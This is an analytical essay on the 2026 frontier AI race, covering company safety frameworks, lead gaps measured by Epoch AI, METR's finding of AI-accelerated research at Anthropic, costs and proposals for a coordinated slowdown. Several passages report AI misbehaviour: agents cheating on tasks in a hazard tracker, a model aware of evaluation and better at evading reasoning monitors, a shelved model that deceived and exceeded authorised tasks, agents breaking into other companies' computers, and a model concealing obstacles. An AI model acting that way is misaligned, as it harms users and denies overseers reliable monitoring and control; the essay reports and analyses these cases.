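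GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI now publishes a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Shaping legislation looks to me like the most valuable effect of the strategy, since a law also binds companies that don't care about their reputation with recruits. But a company that helps write its industry's rules may write them to suit itself. Anthropic faced this criticism in October 2026, during a backlash over a leaked AI safety bill.

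The strength of the frameworks is harder to judge. They sometimes affect what a company does. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model in the company's highest category of cybersecurity risk for the first time, which required stronger safeguards. But each company chooses its own thresholds, decides for itself whether it has crossed them, and can rewrite them. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions, five of them in 2026, and two of those five changed the definition of the threshold that the company met in November.

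Anthropic also loosened an earlier version just before having to apply it. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders, and it began applying the standard to a model that same month. It said the dangers in question didn't call for such protection, because a would-be terrorist is much more likely to trick a public chatbot than to steal a model. Karnofsky agrees that parts of the old standard made little sense. But the company discovered this only when it was about to have to comply.

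### Was there ever a promise to stop?

The largest change was the removal of Anthropic's promise to pause. Karnofsky says such policies were never meant to bind one company regardless of what others did. He says METR's original materials had an escape clause for a company whose competitors were going ahead with equally capable and equally unprotected models. The policies were intended to make companies work harder on safety, embarrass them if they fell short, and give regulators a prototype.

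In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion of the rewrite, one reader objects that an early description of these policies referred only to delaying development "if needed". The reader thinks it would be odd if this had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

Anthropic's own documents support the reader's interpretation. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and mentions no exception for competitors there. The introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the old commitment as one that applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Karnofsky may be right about what he and METR intended, but Anthropic had promised to keep the commitment whatever other developers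 did.

Anthropic dropped the promise before anyone had tested it. The same introduction says that the situation the company feared, in which a careful developer pauses alone, "has not yet arisen".

### What each company may do if its rivals are careless

The three leading Western developers have all written their rivals' behaviour into their frameworks.

| Framework | If rivals... | ...then the developer |
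|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | will clearly not have a "highly capable" model soon | must delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | have such models, or soon will, and all have strong safety measures | must match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | have a much better safety measure that would cost Anthropic no more | must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
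| OpenAI, April 2025 | release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | may relax its own requirements |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | do not adopt similar protocols | may not adopt all of its own |

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, admit publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause still drew criticism when it appeared. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026.

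Anthropic's clauses are the most detailed, and they depend on the meaning of "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improved threefold in a normal year, the combined gain would be ninefold. Doubling the speed of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

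The first clause in the table closely resembles the leader's best strategy in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, which is to be only as careful as its lead allows. The clause does not apply when a competitor is close, because Anthropic can't have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model when OpenAI is a few months behind or ahead.

The second clause could still apply, but a single careless competitor would rule that out too. If each close competitor has an 80 percent chance of having strong safety measures, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 80 percent with one competitor, 51 percent with three and 33 percent with five. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they do, so the chance that the clause applies is lower than these figures. Adding well-resourced developers to the race therefore makes it less likely that the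 most safety-minded framework in the industry will require anyone to wait.

The third clause puts the race to the top in writing. It supports the close-second thesis because any follower that develops a good, affordable safety measure can oblige Anthropic to try to match it.

Anthropic can still be more careful than its policy requires. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. In 2026 it halted some training for several weeks after its agents misbehaved (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), and it later delayed a new model by six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). But outsiders can't plan around such decisions, because these depend on who is in charge at the time. When listeners asked Karnofsky what would make him stop if he ran an AI company, he described a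 model that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would first ask whether a pause would change what anyone else did.

### The case against a careful entrant

A careful company adds to the race it wants to make safer, because its engineers build stronger models and rivals have to respond. Recruiting makes this worse, because Anthropic's reputation attracts some people who would not otherwise have worked on making AI more capable. Karnofsky accepts that progress would be slower without these people.

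His earlier answer was that the effect could be small. In the *Playbook*, he suggested that a careful lab could make large profits without releasing anything more advanced than its competitors already had. That was reasonable advice for a lab that wasn't in the lead. In the 2025 interview, however, he noted that many people considered Anthropic's models the best in the world. A company in that position has given up the restraint that was supposed to keep the harm small. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

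Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic's safety work would have to achieve to make up for this. With three labs racing, shortening everyone's takeoff by a month raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 77 percent. To offset that, Anthropic's published methods would have to reduce the total hazard by about 6 percent. A good method could easily do that if everyone used it. If only Anthropic used it, it would have to cut Anthropic's own share of the hazard by about 17 percent. If Anthropic shortened takeoff by several months, its methods would have to reduce the hazard by much more.

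Investors are a second source of pressure. Karnofsky warned in the same essay that until AI becomes dangerous enough to threaten everyone, a lab can always argue for raising more money and moving faster now in order to do good later. He called helping AI labs the riskiest intervention on his list, because outsiders have no reliable way to know whether a lab's leaders will ever stop making that argument. According to The Next Web, Anthropic weakened its safety pledge, called for a coordinated slowdown and filed to sell shares to the public within about six months of 2026.

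Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei warns about the race while running the company that is winning it. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Karpf does not want the industry to police itself, and thinks regulation should change what companies gain from racing. Karnofsky largely agrees about the remedy, because he sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government rules that apply to everybody. They disagree about whether a company at the front makes such rules more likely or only gets to influence them.

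The opposite criticism is that caution lets somebody worse take the lead. Anthropic finished the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and decided not to release it, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Amodei thinks Anthropic again gave up much of a several-month lead when it held back its Mythos models in 2026.

### Would the others race anyway?

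Karnofsky answers most of these criticisms by arguing that leaving the race would achieve little. He thinks it is wrong to see AI as a prisoner's dilemma, as many people do, in which every company would like to go slowly and hurries only because the others do. In his view, too many of the people involved don't believe in the danger or don't mind it, and if Anthropic withdrew, they would be delighted to have one fewer competitor and more researchers to hire. He compares the situation to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which doesn't mean that someone has "defected in a prisoner's dilemma". He expects that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries stayed out of building AI.

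The events of 2022 fit this view only in part. Anthropic's restraint did not stop OpenAI. But according to later press reports, OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT partly because its staff had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If so, Anthropic sped up the leading company without releasing a product. Karnofsky accepts that withdrawal would have mattered more in the past, when a few worried people ran the leading companies, but he thinks nobody would have made much use of the extra time.

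He also said in 2025 that he would be embarrassed if everyone secretly wanted to slow down, and that he would be especially surprised if Elon Musk did. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Karpf notes that Musk and Altman responded favourably. Demis Hassabis had already been open to a common pause, and OpenAI had paused some of its training before Anthropic did.

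So the description of AI companies as tigers seems less accurate than it did, because at least some of their leaders now say they face the dilemma that Karnofsky said they didn't. Their statements are weak evidence, since a leader who agrees to a slowdown that hasn't happened has given up nothing. Mark Zuckerberg and the Chinese developers, whom Karnofsky also mentioned, may still fit his account.

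Karnofsky's narrower claim, that rivals would not slow down if Anthropic left by itself, has held up better. It has not been tested directly, because no large developer has ever left the frontier. In Gan's model, the others would slow down somewhat, though one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common limit would. This effect is larger than Karnofsky expects but much smaller than his critics hope for. The result supports staying in the race only if Anthropic's presence makes a common rule more likely or its methods make the other developers safer.

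### What required being first

Anthropic's most successful idea, the safety framework, spread when OpenAI had the leading model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks in late 2023 and early 2024. The joint tests of 2025 needed two companies with comparable models, but it didn't matter which was ahead. Amodei writes in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

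A follower still has to be fairly close to the leader. A company two years behind could publish a framework and lobby for a law, but it couldn't study the newest kinds of misbehaviour in its own models, and ambitious researchers would be less likely to choose it over OpenAI. Karnofsky describes the necessary position as "moderately" competitive.

Some benefits do depend on being ahead. Only the developer of a new capability can give defenders early access to it, as Anthropic did with Mythos for a small group of cybersecurity partners. A leader can also use its lead for safety research, and Karnofsky thinks several months could allow an enormous amount of it by AIs about as capable as people. These benefits could be much larger than those that don't depend on being ahead, but a company gets them only if it gives up its lead by waiting, despite pressure from its investors and its rivals' progress.

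## The frontier in 2026: how close the developers are and what happened when one held back

A leader can wait only as long as its lead lasts, so both theses depend on how long real leads are. The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates based on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on it. The table lists some leading models up to late May 2026, each with an earlier model that had already scored at least as high.

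| Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Earlier model at that level | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April | 159.4 | None | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 19 February | 156.6 | None | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 16 April | 156.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 weeks |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April | 155.1 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 9 weeks |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot, China) | 20 April | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5 months |

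The top score changed hands four times in less than four months. Google took it in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI took it back 23 days later. Google regained it on 19 February and held it for two weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. The big American developers were therefore closer together than in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's American rivals start three to nine months behind.

Their exact order is uncertain. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a range of 155.8 to 167.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 a range of 153.1 to 164.1, so the ranges mostly overlap.

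### Turning scores into months

Developers release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score rarely matches an earlier leader's exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to estimate the lag. Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points, falls between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Counting from GPT-5 puts it more than eight months behind, which is too long because Kimi K2.6 scores higher. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro gives five months, which is too short. The essay's preferred method is to fit smooth lines through the scores. A straight line between the two American models gives about seven months.

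Epoch AI uses a more elaborate method for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. To test significance, it draws many random samples of the test results and recalculates every score for each sample. It considers the open-weight model to have plausibly caught up if that model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. The gap between the two dates averages four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

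This rule makes the followers look closer. If the open-weight model's best estimate had to be strictly higher, the average gap would be six months. The average gap in points is eight, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The followers are therefore four, six or more than eight months behind, depending on the definition, so any gap quoted in months should come with its definition.

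Chinese models were further behind for most of the period since 2023. Epoch AI finds an average gap of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14, and every model at the frontier in that time came from the United States. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart, which it calls near parity. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a small difference in scores can represent months of progress. Kimi K2.6 scores about 5 percent below GPT-5.5 Pro, but OpenAI and Google took at least five months to make that much progress. A government therefore can't learn much from a percentage gap about how long it could pause without losing its lead.

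### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public scores can understate the leader's advantage, because companies use their best models before they sell them and sometimes never sell them. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, while its rival finishes an equally good one in May and releases it at once. The releases are a month apart, but the leader was four months ahead. This uncertainty is about as large as the gaps between public releases. Anthropic's six-week delay of a new model in 2026 was nearly as long as the eight weeks between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

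Epoch AI gives another reason to think that open-weight models are further behind than their scores suggest. These models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests.

A company could also have the same model as its rival but get much more research out of it by running it with more computing power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies run their own models with vastly more computing power than their customers can, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

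### Whether automated research is widening the gaps

According to the first-mover thesis, leads will grow once AI does much of the research. The best evidence on this comes from inside Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, which have clear answers.

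The size of the speed-up is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz reports that including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

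METR thinks AI itself is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would keep the speed-up from lasting another year.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic therefore believes it has knowledge that its rivals lack and that could speed them up. This fits Kokotajlo's picture of a lead built on secret ideas, although outsiders can't check how valuable the secrets are.

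A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the people doing the research, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her estimate has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double. For example, if methods used to provide half of all progress, they now have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
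2. Better methods require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that range, or four to nine times.
3. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work. This brings her estimate to roughly ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about twelve times as productive. Cotra compares this to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside the company, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people. If she is right, a follower can't keep up by recruiting alone and needs its own AI that is nearly as good as the leader's internal models. That supports the assumption *AI 2027* depends on, that most of the acceleration comes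 from AI the leader does not share.

In a simpler explanation, no developer is pulling away. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up only in late 2025, which let Anthropic catch up and then take the lead. On this account, METR measured Anthropic benefiting from a method that OpenAI already had.

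METR's figures give this account some support. When it includes models from every developer, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than others do, but late adoption of a rival's method would also fit the figures. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI are among the material Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't settle the question.

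OpenAI's progress has also sped up, on a different measure. In November 2026 it published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

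That does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. Loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader measures of capability, including Epoch AI's index, do not show the same break. METR's researchers suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use a long answer to work something out. A model could then be much better at predicting the next word without being as much better at solving long problems.

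OpenAI's acceleration may come from a backlog of human research rather than from automated research. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. In gw's account, when OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, two years of ordinary human research took effect at once, and it could then train larger models on computing power it already had. If gw is right, the fast decline will end when OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas it could continue or get faster if AI is doing the research.

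The leading developer's lead in months stays the same if the follower gets an equal speed-up that many months later, as in Kokotajlo's comparison with two cars. The lead grows if the follower's speed-up is smaller or comes later than that.

So far, nothing published shows that Anthropic or OpenAI is well ahead of the other. Anthropic's acceleration began around October 2025 and OpenAI's around February 2026, but METR measured the first in test scores and the second in pretraining loss, so the difference between the dates is meaningless. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, gives Anthropic's own loss figures, which makes a direct comparison easier. Loss falls over time at both companies.

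Developers further back have more reason to worry. They have weaker internal models and less computing power to run them, so they may not get as large a speed-up. The open-weight gap has grown only slightly, from three months to four, but Epoch AI's measurements end in May and miss about the last five months of the period METR studied. If automated research does separate the leaders from the rest, these developers should be the first to fall further behind.

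### What it costs to stay at the front

In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed the costs of competing. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but that it had an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to expensive short-term contracts for computing power. The filing also lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

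At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would take about thirteen years to earn $895 billion in revenue. The company raised about $81 billion from its share sale on 19 November, the largest on record, according to the Associated Press. That would cover about an eleventh of the commitments.

A philanthropist can therefore no longer keep a developer at the frontier. A $1 billion grant would be enormous by AI safety standards, but it would pay for only about a thousandth of what Anthropic has promised to spend. Only large technology companies, stock markets and governments have that kind of money. Spending is still rising, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. The close-second thesis requires several well-resourced developers, but investors will support only as many as they expect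 to make a profit.

These debts also make waiting harder. A company with fixed bills for computing power needs revenue every month, and a long pause would leave it paying for chips that earn nothing. So the resources that let a second developer keep up also give it a reason not to pause. This pressure, which the economic models of 2026 mostly leave out, suggests that voluntary restraint is less likely than they imply.

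Staying a few months behind the frontier is much cheaper than leading it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about a tenth of GPT-5's training compute, though its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

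A low-cost follower of this kind can give customers an alternative and limit what the leader charges, but it would be less useful against a misaligned AI. The close-second thesis relies on a rival with comparable resources, because finding and patching flaws across the world's software requires running a great many copies of a good model at once. A follower may also stay close partly by learning from the leader's public models, for example by training on their answers (distillation). If the leader stopped releasing its best models, followers would lose that help when they most needed it.

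### Differences in how models behave

Any case for keeping several developers in the race depends on which developers they are. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. Its results include these:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
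| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In a hundred such runs, a user could expect GPT-6.2 Astra to cheat about once and Grok 4.7 about fifty times. A difference this large supports the view that it matters which developer is first. It also weakens any general argument for adding another competitor, because a second developer whose agents cheat in half their tasks would be a poor choice to inspect the leader's models or defend anyone against them.

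The company that makes a model is not a reliable guide to its behavior, though. Google makes both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Neon, a bigger ratio than the one between Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2. So the earlier distinction between careful and careless leaders is too simple, because one company can sell a fairly well-behaved model and a badly behaved one at the same time. A government that wanted to rely on a second developer would have to test the specific model it planned to use.

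The tracker measures a kind of failure that customers can see, and it provides little evidence about whether a model has hidden aims. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. That could partly explain its rate of 0.8 percent.

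### Anthropic's nineteen days without its best models

Twice in 2026, a leading developer had to do without a model that was ready or nearly ready for customers. The US government caused the first interruption. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers got them back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

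These nineteen days were an opportunity for any rival waiting to take advantage of a delay. But the government was also restraining OpenAI, which at first limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. The episode therefore resembles a partial common rule more than unilateral restraint, and we can't tell from it what OpenAI would have done without that request.

Anthropic's revenue shows no obvious damage from the withdrawal, nearly all of which fell in the second quarter. Revenue that quarter grew by about 144 percent over the previous one, and the company made an operating profit. Growth slowed to 47 percent in the third quarter but still added more than $5 billion. Some customers may have left in June and not come back, and quarterly totals for a company growing this fast could easily hide that. A slowdown after such a quarter also has many possible causes.

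Close competitors probably made the order less disruptive for everyone except Anthropic. Businesses that had relied on the two models could turn to OpenAI or Google for something nearly as good. A government would find it harder to withdraw the best model in the country if the next best were two years behind, because hospitals, banks and its own agencies would lose much more. This benefit doesn't depend on the second company's motives or the soundness of its alignment work, but it is smaller if the reason for withdrawing one model applies equally to rival models.

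The effect on the race towards transformative AI is harder to judge than the effect on sales. METR estimates that progress is now twice as fast as it was, so nineteen days of progress now equals about 38 days at the earlier pace. But taking a model away from customers doesn't by itself stop its developer from using it for research, and internal use would matter most during takeoff.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

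OpenAI made the second decision itself. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

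Anthropic continued to release models. According to Mowshowitz's article of 9 November, it had published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, about six weeks earlier. That was almost the same time as the news about OpenAI. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Training a model takes months, so both came too soon to have been responses to OpenAI's decision.

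OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it went without a new flagship for at most two months longer than it had planned. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so OpenAI gave up less than the word "shelved" suggests. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. A month later, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the models in Gray Swan's table above, so OpenAI's caution did not leave the company with an obviously inferior product.

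There is little evidence about OpenAI's customers. A Fortune headline in early December described the company's revenue growth as reportedly stagnating, which would fit a loss of business to Anthropic. But many things can slow a company's growth, and no published figures link the reported slowdown to the missing update to one model.

OpenAI's decision does not fit well with the simplest version of the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, which predicts that OpenAI would accept more risk to keep up with Anthropic, which was level or slightly ahead. Instead, OpenAI held back a nearly finished product, which is better evidence of caution than a promise. The prediction may fail because a deceptive model is bad for business. An agent that exceeds its instructions can damage a customer's systems, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into other companies' computers that summer. After such an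 accident, a company may lose more by releasing a flawed model than by releasing it a month late. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests visibly, however. A model that passed them while hiding its aims would have given OpenAI no reason to stop.

### How much two delays can prove

The two episodes suggest that a developer at the front can lose a few weeks without losing its place in the market, but they can't establish much more. Nobody knows how Anthropic and OpenAI would have done without the interruptions, and both companies were growing and releasing other models at the time. Both delays were also shorter than the uncertainty in the measured leads, so public scores might not have shown even a real change of position.

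Neither episode tests whether rivals slow down when one company does. In June the government restrained two companies, and in the autumn Anthropic's release was under way before the company could have known that OpenAI's would not happen. A better test would be for one company to announce a delay in advance and keep to it for several months while its competitors were free to continue.

The closest thing to such a test is Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022. The result is less encouraging, because the company then needed about three years to reach the front. Being first to the public may have been worth more in 2022 than it is now, because the technology was new to most customers. But the 2022 delay lasted months, whereas Anthropic's customers waited less than three weeks in June 2026.

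## Plans for the leading developers to slow down together

A developer that slows down alone risks falling behind, so many people in the industry want a common rule. In Gan's model, such a rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. Four plans appeared in the second half of 2026. They differ in how many developers they cover and in how they would affect the gap between the leader and the others.

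| Plan | Developers covered | Limit on speed | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2040: Plan A (July) | All of them, through the US and Chinese governments | A capability ceiling that both countries raise together | Nearly closes it |
| The "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July) and the AI Futures Project's options for the US (August) | About three American companies | Several possible rules | Mostly keeps the American order, but lets China catch up |
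| White House Accord (September) | Five American developers, plus the chip company Nvidia | None | None |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal (November) | Every frontier developer | Capability limits, not yet set | Could close it at each limit |

The Accord is the only one that companies have signed, and it does nothing to slow them down.

### Why Plan A has several near-equals

In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project described one company pulling ahead. *AI 2040*, which it published in July, describes a scenario in which nobody does, and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

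Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains the bargain. In the late 2020s the US government realises that it can't control AI while racing China, so the president proposes joint regulation. China's leaders share some of the American fears, and an enforced tie would suit them because they are losing the race. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models, but only in data centres that both countries monitor and only up to a capability ceiling. The two governments raise the ceiling together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and use AIs of that level to work on alignment.

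Kokotajlo's group still holds the same view of how a race would go. *AI 2027* was a forecast, and even its happier ending left a small committee in control of the best AI. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the group wants to avoid both loss of human control and a temporary monopoly over superintelligence by a few executives, officials or states. A careful monopolist might prevent loss of human control, but its monopoly would still be one of the outcomes the group wants to avoid.

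The deal also requires parties that are nearly equal. China would have little reason to sign an agreement that kept it in second place, which is roughly what the Baruch Plan asked of the Soviet Union. In the scenario, AIs from other companies and countries watch what each AI does and report anything suspicious to people. An AI two years behind the one it was watching would probably miss too much. Supporters of the close-second thesis hope for this kind of mutual checking, but it would fail if the AIs shared the same flaw.

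Open research would keep the developers evenly matched. In Rodriguez and Cox's interview, Kokotajlo's first principle is buying time and his second is "total research transparency", so that projects stop hoarding secrets for competitive reasons. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* adds that transparency would also improve safety, because people could learn which practices are dangerous and stop using them.

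### How the two countries would catch cheating

Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. It would rely on tracking AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips, including Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few can manufacture them, including TSMC, Intel and SMIC. The two governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check that they did.

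Existing chips are slightly harder to control. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records would help trace the rest. Kokotajlo's group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of them. The owners would move these chips to licensed sites, where each country's inspectors could check the other's monitoring equipment. That equipment would take a year or two to prepare.

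The group calculates that a secret project using only the remaining 1.5 percent of chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The inspectors therefore don't have to find everything, as long as any secret project is too small to finish before the open one.

This limits how long the deal can work. It could also collapse for ordinary political reasons, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did within a few years. Meanwhile, chips and training methods would keep improving. If training became ten times as efficient, the hidden 1.5 percent of the chips could do what 15 percent can do today.

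One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks the plan's main weakness is that researchers who publish freely might discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case controlling large data centres would achieve little. The reader would restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearances, much as governments restrict knowledge of nuclear weapons. A member of the project replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy would not protect the deal either, because if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other noticing.

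Another critic, who helped to produce the scenario, would severely restrict the supply of chips and let research on algorithms continue, whereas Plan A holds back algorithms while the world builds many more data centres. The critic's approach might gain 15 to 30 years, and a sudden discovery would do less damage because there would be fewer chips in the world.

The critics are right that openness has a drawback. It closes the gap between the leading developers, but it also helps everyone else catch up with them. Plan A can allow many nearly equal developers only because it controls the chips, and that control weakens as training gets cheaper.

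Anthropic's essay on staying ahead of China contains a more basic objection, that the main task for democracies is to avoid squandering their lead in computing power. An enforced tie would give up much of that lead in exchange for time. Whether this is a good trade depends on how the danger of misaligned AI compares with the danger of a stronger Chinese government.

Countries that are tied in AI might not stay tied in other things, such as the size of their economies. If AI made the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would grow about ninefold in ten years. Plan A therefore limits the fastest growth to special zones that both countries monitor.

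### Pacing the American companies first

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, a more modest request than a treaty. The Next Web reported a first count of 1,134 signatories on 28 July (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the blogger Simon Willison gives a later total of 1,324.

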